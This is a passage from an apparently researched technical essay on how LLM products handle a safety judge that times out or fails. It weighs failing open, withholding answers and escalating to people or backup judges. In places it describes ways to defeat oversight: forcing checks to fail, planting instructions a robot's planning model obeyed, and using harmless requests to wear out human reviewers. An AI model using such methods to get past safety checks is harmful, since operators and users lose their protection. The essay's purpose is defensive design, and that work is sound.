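The harmful share of unchecked drafts equals the harmful share of all drafts, multiplied by the no-verdict rate for harmful drafts and divided by the overall no-verdict rate. In the second row, that is 0.1% × 5% ÷ 1% = 0.5%. The overall no-verdict rate is 1% in every row, so an operator who watches only that number can't tell whether the product is releasing 10 harmful drafts a day or 500.

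A judge might fail more often on harmful drafts because they are long or because their contents trigger a refusal. The judge's host can also cause these failures. According to Microsoft, Azure rejects a prompt with an HTTP 400 error if its filter finds harmful content there. The judge's prompt includes the draft, so if the judge runs on Azure and the draft came from a model hosted elsewhere, Azure may reject the call because the draft is harmful. A product that fails open on every error would then release a draft that Azure's filter had just identified as harmful.

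This fault is easy to fix. The error carries the code `content_filter`, so the program can tell it apart from a dropped connection and block the draft. People can also make checks fail on purpose, which would further raise the share of harmful drafts.

Timeouts could also fall mainly on harmless drafts, if most long drafts are harmless reports and most harmful drafts are short. If the judge is completely down, there is no selection, because every draft goes unchecked. The 167,000 drafts left unjudged by a four-hour outage would include roughly 167 harmful ones. The second premise therefore applies mainly to partial failures, such as daily timeouts.

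A team can find out which case it is in by running the judge again on the drafts it missed and comparing the share it flags with the share it flags among typical drafts. The team should not assume that every flagged draft is harmful, because the judge also flags some harmless ones. Suppose it catches every harmful draft but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 110 of 10,000 typical drafts, about 10 of them harmful, and about 150 of the 10,000 unchecked drafts if 50 of those are harmful. Drafts that the judge again declines to assess need a different judge or a person.

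Modern models are already trained to avoid harmful answers, so few drafts may be harmful. If only 0.001% are, the product creates 10 harmful drafts a day. If the check fails on 5% of those and the product returns them anyway, it releases one every two days. That rate may be acceptable for ordinary text, and it depends on the share of harmful drafts as much as on how often the check fails.

Training is less reliable when someone is trying to get around it. Weng and colleagues tested 58 weaknesses against a live model. The harmful value got through in 36 cases, and the model or its host's safety system refused to produce it in 15. In the other seven, the model made no mistake or the researchers couldn't complete the test. They used only one model and tried up to ten wordings before giving up, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. They also warn that replacing the model can remove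 this protection without any change to the product's code.

Training also doesn't cover every rule a product has to enforce. A general-purpose model isn't specifically trained to withhold a company's unreleased prices, or to show an address only to the customer entitled to see it. For rules like these, the check may be the only protection.

### Later steps that rely on the check

The Gemini CLI guards show how one failure can disable several protections. Suppose the first of two checks approves 50 harmful drafts, and the second normally catches 90% of harmful drafts. The second check stops 45 of them if it examines each draft itself, but none if it acts only when the first check reports an error.

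An unchecked message saved in the chat history can affect later answers. The OpenAI guide tells programmers to save a message to the conversation only after the checks pass, because the application resends the whole history to the model on each turn. But with the library's default setting, a broken check raises no error, so OpenAI's sample code would save the unchecked message and the answer as if both had passed.

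A later check can catch that message only if it reads far enough back in the conversation. TrueFoundry's checks read the whole conversation by default, so a check that recovers on the next turn could still find the problem. Customers can save time by checking only the latest message, but later checks then won't read the unchecked one.

Other systems pass a model's output straight to another model. Weng and colleagues found such chains in six of the systems they studied, with up to 12 steps in STORM. If a check fails at an early step, the later models may build on an unchecked draft.

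Replacing one check with another can create a similar dependency. On Google's platform, a request that names a Model Armor template uses that template in place of the platform's own safety filters. Google Cloud doesn't specify whether those filters return if Model Armor becomes unreachable. Customers who assume they do should test it, because if the filters don't return, the model's own training may be the only safeguard.

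One objection to withholding unchecked drafts is that many checks are advisory, meaning the product shows the draft whatever the result. For example, if a product records a politeness score but shows rude answers anyway, a missing score makes no difference to the user. TrueFoundry's "Audit" setting works like this. It would make little sense to withhold a draft because the audit failed to run when the product wouldn't withhold it for a violation.

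The objection applies only if the check is advisory. If the product withholds a draft when the check returns "block", the check is part of the product's protection, even if the programmers call it a reviewer. An advisory check can also become part of that protection later, for example when someone removes a manual approval step because the check now looks at every draft. The failure policy should change at the same time.

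### Harms that cannot be undone

Microsoft's announcement of the Copilot Studio feature gives the example of an agent about to send an email that contains too much information. The outside security service can stop the email, but if the service takes 1.1 seconds to reply, the default setting lets the agent send it. The administrator may later be able to use the audit log to understand what happened, but not to retrieve the email.

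Agents often act without anyone looking at the model's output first. Weng and colleagues found that 73% of the outputs that could steer a program, or that the program ran as code, went only to the program or to other models.

Some text also can't be taken back. If a chatbot shows one customer's medical details to another, deleting the message doesn't make the reader forget them. Pan's complaint about late redaction is strongest in cases like this.

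Failing closed also causes harm. Someone who needs to know tonight how to appeal against an eviction may be worse off with no answer than with one that is almost certainly fine. An agent that stops halfway through a task may have cancelled the old flight without booking the new one. In the second row of the table above, failing closed stops 50 harmful drafts but also withholds 9,950 harmless ones.

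Adding a check that can block answers also makes the product less reliable. If the main model and the judge are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are available about 99% of the time. Over a 30-day month, the time without a normal answer rises from 3.6 hours to about 7.2. After outages, some infrastructure companies have chosen to fail open for this reason.

### The case for a reviewer that never blocks

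A3E Ecosystem takes the argument about downtime furthest in *Fail-Open LLM Architecture*. The company, which builds trading and content systems, argues that a reviewer, a second model that checks the first model's decision, should never stop that decision from going out. If the reviewer fails, the program logs a warning and returns the original output. Otherwise, the company says, the least reliable model determines whether the whole system works.

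The company's main example has a reviewer that can approve, adjust or reject an output. The company claims that for customer service drafts, product recommendations and trading signals, sending a slightly worse output does much less harm than sending nothing. The essay gives no measurements to support this, but it is plausible for many products. If a shopping site's reviewer normally improves the order of ten recommendations, the original order will serve customers better than an empty page.

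The argument holds when the first model's output is acceptable, the reviewer mainly improves its quality, and someone can correct a mistake later. A safety judge is different because it is meant to find the few drafts that are much worse than the rest. Even if the average unchecked draft is only slightly worse than a checked one, as the essay assumes, nearly all the expected harm may come from one draft in a thousand.

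A3E Ecosystem makes exceptions to the "never" in its essay's subtitle. It says that regulated uses, such as medical advice, and systems that move money must not let drafts through when the reviewer fails, and that authorization checks should fail closed. A judge that decides whether an agent may send an email or delete a file does much the same job as an authorization check, so by the essay's reasoning it should fail closed too.

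The exception for money is hard to apply to the company's trading signal engine, in which the company says every model stage fails open. Failing open may be reasonable if a person reads the signal and decides whether to trade. But if another program trades on the signal automatically, the signal moves money and the exception should apply. The essay doesn't specify which the company does.

The comparison with "nothing" also leaves out some options. In the essay's sample code, when the reviewer rejects an output, a function named `downgrade_to_safe` replaces it with a safer one. The program could also return a safe default when the reviewer is down, though the function would need some changes because it uses the reviewer's reasons for the rejection.

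The essay's advice on monitoring is useful whichever policy a team chooses. It recommends counting how often the reviewer succeeds, adjusts an output, rejects one, or fails and lets the original through. It treats a failure rate above 5% as a warning sign and suggests a faster reviewer or a second provider.

The essay's 5% warning level is probably much too high for a safety check. With a million drafts a day, the team would get no warning until 50,000 a day were going out unchecked. If 0.1% of drafts are harmful and failures are random, those would include 50 harmful ones. If harmful drafts are five times as likely to get no verdict, there would be 250. A team that could accept only five harmful drafts a day would then need to keep the no-verdict rate at or below 0.1%.

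## Abstaining: withholding the answer

Abstaining needs no second judge or on-call staff, and it keeps unchecked text from reaching the user. But the user gets no answer, and how much that matters depends on who is asking and why.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

A user who gets no answer usually can't tell which of four things happened.

| What happened | What the product knows about the draft | What may help |
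|---|---|---|
| The model refused | The draft is itself a refusal | A clearer question |
| The judge returned "block" | The judge found a violation | A new draft |
| The judge was unsure | The judge's estimate of the risk | More evidence, a stronger judge or a person |
| The judge gave no verdict and the product abstained | Only how often drafts are harmful in general | Another judge call, now or later |

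A refusal comes from the model that writes the draft. Agents can also decline to act, which *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to do so, calls "abstention". In partial abstention, the agent blocks the problematic step and completes the safe ones. These decisions depend on the task, whereas a product that abstains because its check is down would withhold the draft whether or not it was safe.

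Mixing up these events credits the wrong component. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) tested a gate that compares a robot's proposed actions with a mission signed by its operator. The researchers planted false instructions, such as a printed note with a new destination, where the robot's planning model could read them. The model followed them in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. In the other 131 trials the gate had nothing to reject, so the paper doesn't count them as successes for the gate. A product's logs should also record these events separately, because a rise in refusals points to the model, while a rise in missing verdicts points to the judge or its host.

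### When the judge is unsure

Researchers also use "abstain" for a judge that is working normally but isn't confident enough to decide. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on machines that recognize printed characters. In a 1970 paper, Chow analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejecting hard cases. If a correct decision carries no penalty, the machine should reject a case when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, the machine should reject any case in which its best guess is less than 90% likely to be right.

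A safety judge can err by releasing a harmful draft or by blocking a harmless one, and the first error is usually much worse. Suppose the first carries a loss of 100, the second a loss of 2, and holding a draft back for review a loss of 1. To minimize the expected loss, the judge should allow a draft if the chance of harm is below 1%, block it if the chance is above 50%, and abstain in between. It should therefore abstain even when a draft is 95% likely to be harmless.

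These thresholds work only if the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set thresholds from data instead. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct:

- The judge first relies on its own knowledge. The program calculates an uncertainty score from the probabilities the model gives to its possible verdicts, and accepts the verdict if the score is below a first threshold.
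- Otherwise, the program searches the web, adds the top three results to the judge's prompt and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
- If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and the program flags the answer for a person.

The researchers choose the thresholds using a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. For each pair of thresholds, they count the errors among the accepted verdicts and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence. The limit allows for luck in a small sample, so it is still about 3% when there are no errors in 100 accepted verdicts. They then pick the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the limit below a target.

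With a target of 20%, one small judge accepted only 7% of its verdicts on a set of general-knowledge questions without web search, and 82% with it. With a target of 5%, the same judge accepted practically none, even with web search. A product that set a strict target for a weak judge would therefore withhold nearly every answer, even when the system was working normally.

The method's guarantee assumes that later cases resemble the sample, which is doubtful when attackers choose their own wording. Badshah and colleagues tested it on factual questions, so their results may not carry over to safety rules. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that on prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge it tested performed near chance yet was confident, so a confidence threshold would accept many of those verdicts.

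Even so, an unsure judge provides information that is missing when the judge is down. Suppose 0.1% of drafts are harmful, and the judge gives one draft a 40% chance of being harmful. If that estimate is sound, the draft is 400 times as risky as the average draft. If the judge is down, the only estimate available is the 0.1% base rate.

With the values above, the product should withhold the draft with a 40% chance of harm, since releasing it has an expected loss of 40. Releasing an unjudged draft has an expected loss of only 0.1, compared with 1 for withholding it. Withholding an unjudged draft becomes the better choice only if releasing a harmful draft is more than 1,000 times as bad as withholding a draft, or more than 200 times as bad if drafts that get no verdict are five times as likely to be harmful. The case for abstaining during an outage therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst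 drafts could be. A ratio of 1,000 to one is hard to believe for a chatbot that recommends films, but easy to believe for an agent that can email customer records to strangers.

Programs can easily fail to distinguish an LLM judge that is unsure from one that has crashed. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the statistics library MAPIE, uses simulated scores for how likely an answer is to contain invented information. The program accepts answers that score 0.40 or less, flags those that score 0.50 or more, and abstains on the rest, about 8%. If a crash left a score blank, the code would return the same blank result as it does when the judge is unsure. If a programmer replaced the blank score with 0, the program would accept the answer as sound.

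### The case for withholding by default

The classic argument for abstaining comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the system instead grants access by default, a mistake tends to let in someone who should be kept out, and people may not notice for a long time.

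The second kind includes STORM's topic check, which approves anything that doesn't start with "No", and the defaults that Mend and OpenAI call "fail-safe".

Abstaining makes a failed safety check easier to notice because users complain. If a chatbot abstains on every question, its operators will probably hear about it within minutes, whereas if it releases every draft unchecked, most users will get a good answer and have nothing to report. This advantage is smaller for occasional timeouts, since a user who gets one apology may just ask again.

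*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) applies the principle to a judge that checks a programmer's prompt for passwords, personal data and confidential business information before it reaches a coding agent. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if the judge takes longer than 10 seconds, the call fails, the program can't parse the reply, or the reply contains an unrecognized decision. The researchers justify this by arguing that a missed secret causes "irreversible data exposure", while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer".

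Their comparison is convincing for a single prompt but less so for an outage, when PolicyGuard would block every prompt from every developer until the judge recovered. Some developers might then paste their code into another tool with no check, so the company would lose the protection as well as the work.

The test results also show how much the treatment of unreadable replies matters. Of 927 test prompts, 559 were harmless, and PolicyGuard wrongly blocked 17 of those (3.0%). But the judge's reply was valid JSON, the format PolicyGuard had asked for, in only 834 of the 927 cases. The researchers used a more forgiving parser to recover the other 93. If PolicyGuard had blocked all 93 and they were spread evenly across the prompts, it would have blocked about 13% of the harmless ones. Two of the three other models they tried returned valid JSON every time, so a team planning to fail closed should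 compare judges on format as well as accuracy. (Both were worse at catching sensitive prompts.)

PolicyGuard returns the same "block" for these failures as for a leaked password, so during an outage a developer may search the prompt for a secret that isn't there.

### What it costs in availability

A product that fails closed gives no answer when either the model or the judge is down. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, users go without answers for about 87 hours a year, compared with about 44 if the product relied on the model alone.

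If the model and the judge fail independently, total downtime is close to the worst case of 88 hours, which would occur if they never failed at the same time. If they always failed together, the total would stay at 44 hours, because there would be no draft to check whenever the judge was down. Hosting the judge with the model's provider may therefore add less downtime than hosting it elsewhere, although both would then depend on one company.

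| Setup that fails closed, model available 99.5% | Hours a year without answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 44 |
| One judge, available 99.9% | 53 |
| One judge, available 99.5% | 87 |
| Three judges, each available 99.5%, all required | 174 |

The figures in the table are calculated for independent failures and exclude timeouts during normal operation. If the time limit is set at the judge's 99th percentile response time, the product withholds about 1% of its drafts even when nothing is down. Over a year, this loses as many answers as 87 more hours of downtime would, twice as many as the judge's outages do. A longer time limit may recover more answers than a more reliable host would.

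### Two checks that took services down

Google Cloud and Cloudflare both had outages in 2025 in which a faulty check stopped legitimate traffic, and both companies then promised to fail open.

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full. According to the report, a component called Service Control helps ensure that each request to Google's services is authorized and within its quota. In May 2025, Google added a quota check whose code couldn't handle blank fields. The code didn't run during the gradual release because no policy yet triggered it. On June 12, a policy with blank fields was copied around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

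Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region, because copies of Service Control restarted without randomized backoff and overloaded a database.

Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed. Failing open is sensible for a quota check, since a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour mostly just uses extra computing time, but it would be reckless for authorization, where it could let strangers read private data. Google didn't specify in its report which functions the promise covers. Isolation would have helped whether the checks failed open or closed, because a crash in the quota code would not have stopped the other checks.

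The Cloudflare outage began while the company, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. On December 5, its engineers switched off an internal testing tool that didn't support the change, which exposed an old bug in the code that processes firewall rules. The affected servers returned errors to visitors for about 25 minutes, and the outage hit customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). TechInformed reported that Claude.ai was among the sites that went down.

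Cloudflare said it was replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". If a configuration file was corrupt, its systems would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it, and some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) calls this choice a trade-off between security and reliability. On December 5, failing open would have kept the websites up but left them without those firewall rules just after the React flaw became public. A newspaper would probably accept 25 minutes without the rules, but a bank might not.

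By May 2026, Cloudflare had made its policy more selective. It now tries first to use the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If it can't, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. A product with a judge can also fall back on its last working configuration. If someone misspells the judge's name in a settings file, the program can load the previous settings and still get a real verdict. It should not reuse an earlier verdict, because that verdict was about a different draft.

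Both outages came from bugs, so neither tested a deliberate decision to fail closed. The faulty checks also controlled access to whole services, whereas a chatbot that abstains can keep its search box, help pages and saved conversations working. But for a user who needs an answer, a planned abstention can be as bad as an accidental one, and the two outages show how quickly operators give up on failing closed when nearly all the blocked traffic is harmless.

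### Emergencies

Suppose someone tells a health chatbot that they have swallowed a whole packet of painkillers. The model drafts a reply, but the judge times out before establishing whether the advice is right. Withholding correct advice could delay treatment, while releasing a draft that wrongly says the dose is harmless could kill the person.

A bare "please try again later" is a bad reply to this person. The product can still withhold the draft and show a fixed message, approved in advance by a clinician, that includes the local emergency number. The product shouldn't rely on a model to decide who sees the number, since that model may be down too. A health or companionship product can include the number in every withholding message, though most users won't need it. In products for clinicians, staff can also go back to triaging patients by hand.

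Users in a mental-health crisis may also have answers withheld more often than other users. If the judge often refuses to assess conversations about suicide, a product with a low overall abstention rate could still be withholding answers mainly from people in crisis. The team can test for this by running the judge on such conversations and counting how often it returns no verdict.

Withholding new commands may not stop a robot that is already moving. If the safety check between the planning model and the motors crashes while the robot is crossing a room, the robot may continue at the same speed because its last command is still in effect.

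AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, rejecting them if the operator's signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a required field is missing, the robot's information about its surroundings is out of date, or the program checking the policy has an error. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a small separate set of pre-authorized emergency actions: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and asking a person for help. They also warn that the controller must not carry out the model's raw command just because the gate has crashed.

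The robot may use each emergency action only under narrow conditions, because none of the actions is always safe. A delivery robot that stops in a fire exit blocks it, and a robot arm that lets go of a heavy load may drop it on someone. The paper also describes how attackers can exploit the emergency set by using false warnings to keep a robot stopped. The design is promising but needs more testing, since Chepuri and Srivastava have so far tested the gate in software and left trials in a robot simulator for later.

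Software agents could use a similar list. An agent whose check fails halfway through a booking might have standing permission to save its progress, release a seat it has reserved and notify the user, but not to pay for anything. The list has to be short and fixed in advance, or it becomes a way around the check.

### What to tell the user

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that visitors to affected sites saw error pages in the November 2025 outage and blank pages in the December one. A blank page is a worse way to abstain than an error page, because the visitor can't tell whether the fault lies with the site, the connection or their own device.

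A chatbot's message could read: "We can't show an answer right now because an automatic check did not finish. This is a fault on our side. We have saved your question and have not sent your email. If this is urgent, call the number below." A statement like the one about the email is important in any product that can take actions, because a user who isn't sure whether a payment went through may pay again.

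The message shouldn't accuse the user of breaking a rule or assure them that the question was fine, because the judge reached no verdict. It doesn't need to name the failed check, since that would mostly help someone trying to make the check fail.

Asking users to try again is reasonable after a single timeout, but during an outage their retries add to the judge's load. The product can instead save the draft, send it to the judge once service returns, and notify the user if it passes. In a long outage, users also need to know when to check back. Cloudflare now posts updates at regular intervals, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when nothing has changed.

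The withholding message also has to appear when other systems are down. Google took about an hour to post its first report on the Service Control outage because the outage had also taken down its status page. The message is safest as fixed text stored in the application, which can then show it without calling a model, a database or the provider that has just failed.

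## Escalating to a person or a second check

A product that abstains withholds every unjudged draft, including the 99.9% that are harmless in the running example. Escalation sends these drafts to a person or a backup judge, who can still clear some of them. People read too slowly to review more than a few drafts. A backup judge is fast enough for a chatbot, but it may apply the rules differently.

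### A queue with a deadline

Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for software that controls what agents may do, describes an agent that tries to transfer $5,000 to a vendor. The program writes a request giving the agent's name, the action and the reason, adds it to a queue as "pending", and suspends the agent. A manager sees the request on a dashboard or in a chat tool and approves or denies it, and the program records who decided.

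If nobody responds within 300 seconds, the program denies the transfer. A developer can change this default to allow, but Microsoft argues that an unanswered request shouldn't silently become an approval, since an unimportant action wouldn't have needed a reviewer. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program for workflow software, also cancels the action after a timeout. Agno's *Confirmation Timeout Example*, from the manual of an agent framework, lets the developer choose the outcome through the on_timeout setting. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests alerting a second reviewer or a manager, and typically blocking the action as a last resort.

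Escalation therefore needs its own rule for what happens when no one reviews the draft. A product that holds a draft for five minutes and then releases it unread has still failed open. AWS warns that without a deadline, an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewers are away.

Even a short queue is too slow for live chat. A chatbot that must respond within 8 seconds has to show its withholding message first and deliver the draft later if a reviewer approves it. Late approvals are riskier for actions than for chat replies, because the facts may have changed during the wait. For example, someone else may already have paid the vendor, so the program should check again before it sends the money.

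### How many drafts people can read

Suppose 20 reviewers each clear 60 drafts an hour. The table shows how long they need for the product with a million drafts a day.

| What happened | Drafts held | Time for 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One day of timeouts at 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
| One day of timeouts at 1% | 10,000 | 8.3 hours |
| Three-hour judge outage | 125,000 | 104 hours |
| Ten-hour judge outage | 417,000 | 347 hours |

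A team of reviewers can handle the daily timeouts if the time limit is generous. After a three-hour outage, the same team would need 13 eight-hour days to clear the backlog. Reviewing the drafts as they arrived would have taken about 700 reviewers.

During the outage, nearly 700 drafts arrive each minute and the reviewers clear 20. With a five-minute deadline, about 97% of the drafts expire unread, so the rule for expired drafts determines what happens to almost all of them. If a developer has set that rule to let drafts through, the product is failing open while its managers believe that people are reviewing the drafts.

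Large platforms have the same problem on ordinary days. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's spring 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. A reviewer who read 60 posts an hour for 160 hours a month could read about one in 400 of that share.

Once the judge recovers, it can clear the queue much faster than people can. With spare capacity for 10 calls a second, it would get through 125,000 drafts in about three and a half hours. During the outage, reviewers should work on drafts that can't wait for the judge to recover and clear the queue.

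### Choosing which drafts people see

The 20 reviewers can read 1,200 of the roughly 41,700 drafts that arrive each hour, or 2.9%. The team has to choose which drafts they read without the judge's score, since the judge is down. AWS recommends fixed rules based on the type of action and what it affects, because text that manipulates an agent could also persuade a language model to rate the action as low-risk. Its baseline lets read-only actions proceed, sends low-risk changes to one reviewer, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In Microsoft's tutorial, the program also always blocks some actions, such as deleting a database, without asking anyone.

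In an outage, the best drafts to send to reviewers are those that could cause harm whether they are released or withheld. A promotional email to 10,000 customers can wait for the judge, but a payment due tonight may not. If 2% of drafts propose urgent actions like that payment, reviewers will receive 2,500 of them in three hours. They can read at most 3,600 in that time, which leaves some room for breaks and difficult cases.

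Learning to defer is the study of when a model should decide a case and when it should pass the case to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) bases the penalty for deferring on the person's expected error, whereas earlier methods, following Chow, used a fixed penalty for each case the model declined to decide. If a model is bad at recognizing one type of melanoma but the doctor is worse, the model should still decide. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that chooses who decides. When only errors count, the best rule is to defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Both papers assume that the person is available whenever the model defers.

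Later work drops that assumption. Lykouris and Weng add a review queue with limited staff, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the availability and accuracy of experts change over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy defers a case only if the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the loss from review, including the delay that one more case causes for later ones. Suppose a harmful release causes a loss of 100 and a draft has a 5% chance of being harmful, so the expected loss from releasing it is 5. The draft is worth reviewing if the loss from review is 2 with an empty queue, but not if a backlog has raised it to 8.

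In Saketos and colleagues' model, the total penalty for delay grows faster than the backlog. If experts finish one case per step and each waiting case adds a penalty of 1 per step, the total is 55 for clearing a queue of 10 and 5,050 for clearing a queue of 100. When the queue is full, the system has to release the language model's answer, which in a safety product would mean failing open. A product that can also abstain should compare review with releasing the draft or withholding it, whichever carries the lower penalty. Their model also assumes that the experts are always right.

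### How well people review

Harmful drafts are rare, and people tend to miss rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

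In the study, majority votes by groups of seven missed rare cases more often than individual reviewers did. If each person misses just over half of the rare cases, the majority of a group is even more likely to miss them. A majority vote among three tired reviewers could therefore be a poor safeguard.

The students weren't professionals, and cell images differ from text, so the 51.1% doesn't apply directly to a review team. But harmful drafts in the running example are a hundred times rarer than those cancerous cells. A reviewer reading random drafts at 60 an hour would see a harmful one about every 17 hours.

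Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The workers received feedback on some images whose correct labels were already known. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were, even though 20% of the other images were cancerous in both cases. A review team could similarly mix known harmful drafts into the queue and promptly tell reviewers when they miss one. This uses some of the team's capacity, but it also measures how often reviewers miss harmful drafts.

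Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, from 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Some of this change may have been reasonable, because the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of growing backlogs.

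People who approve actions on their own computers behave similarly. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 cases, and the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in that file.

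Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, and then the chance of a correct decision drops by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. When the program escalated all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers, so the 64% is useless as a target. But the simulation shows how sending more drafts to people could make a product less safe.

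An attacker could exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, when the program escalated 88% of routine actions, sending 50 harmless actions first got the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack still failed after 50 harmless actions. A judge outage that sends every draft to the queue would overload reviewers in the same way, even without an attacker.

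A machine's suggestion can also mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings supposedly made by an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

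If a backup judge has already scored a draft, the reviewer should probably record a decision before seeing the score. Rejecting should also take no more work than approving. A form that asks for a written reason only for rejections encourages tired reviewers to approve.

### Why a backup judge needs its own threshold

A backup judge can often answer within a second or two, so the user may not notice the switch. The product should call the backup only when the first judge returns no verdict, never after a block. The backup also needs its own time limit and a rule for what happens if it fails, and it helps little if it shares a host with the first judge.

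The old threshold may not work with the new judge. The scores may even run in opposite directions. LiteLLM's judge blocks drafts that score too low, while the MAPIE example flags answers that score too high. Two judges that both score harm from 0 to 1 can still use the scale differently, so a draft that gets 0.7 from one may get 0.3 from the other.

They may also disagree about what counts as harmful. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing model safety, compared its language-model judge with WildGuard, a smaller safety classifier. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared WildGuard with Meta's Llama Guard 3. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared two people's judgments with those of a language model.

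| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge and WildGuard | 1,175 replies to single requests | 98.3% | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge and WildGuard | 290 turns from longer attacks | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 | 200 replies | 93.0% | 0.84 |
| Two people and a language-model judge | 1,050 replies | 90.3% | 0.72 |

Raw agreement can mislead when harmful drafts are rare. If 0.1% of drafts are harmful, a broken judge that allows everything agrees with a perfect judge 99.9% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement.

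In the longer attacks, the language-model judge flagged 35% of the replies under its strict definition of compliance, and WildGuard flagged 59%. WildGuard counts partial compliance as harmful, including many replies framed as fiction or role-play. A product that switched from that judge to WildGuard during an outage would block many more of these replies, even if both models were working as designed.

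WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 disagreed on 14 of the 200 replies, and each was the stricter model on seven. Making either model's threshold stricter or more lenient would settle some of these disagreements but not all of them.

### Calibrating the backup in advance

The team can run both judges on the same human-labeled drafts and use the results to choose a threshold for the backup. A random sample of 10,000 drafts would contain only about 10 harmful ones, so the team has to add more. Drafts that the first judge blocked are easy to find, but they don't include the harmful drafts it missed, so the team also needs examples from user reports, deliberate attacks and human review.

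Suppose the tests give the following catch rates and false alarm rates. The last two columns show what those rates would produce in a three-hour outage in which 125 of 125,000 drafts are harmful.

| Judge and threshold | Harmful drafts caught | Harmless drafts blocked | Harmful drafts released | Harmless drafts blocked in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 6 | 1,249 |
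| Backup, 0.5 | 70% | 0.5% | 38 | 624 |
| Backup, 0.2 | 95% | 4% | 6 | 4,995 |

The backup releases six times as many harmful drafts with the copied threshold. With the lower threshold, it matches the first judge's catch rate but blocks four times as many harmless drafts. An operator who watches only the block rate might prefer the copied threshold because users would complain less.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests several ways to make guard models' confidence match their accuracy. One is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two possible verdicts, this leaves the ranking of the drafts unchanged and never moves a probability across 0.5. It can bring the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy, but the team in the example would still have to lower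 the backup's threshold.

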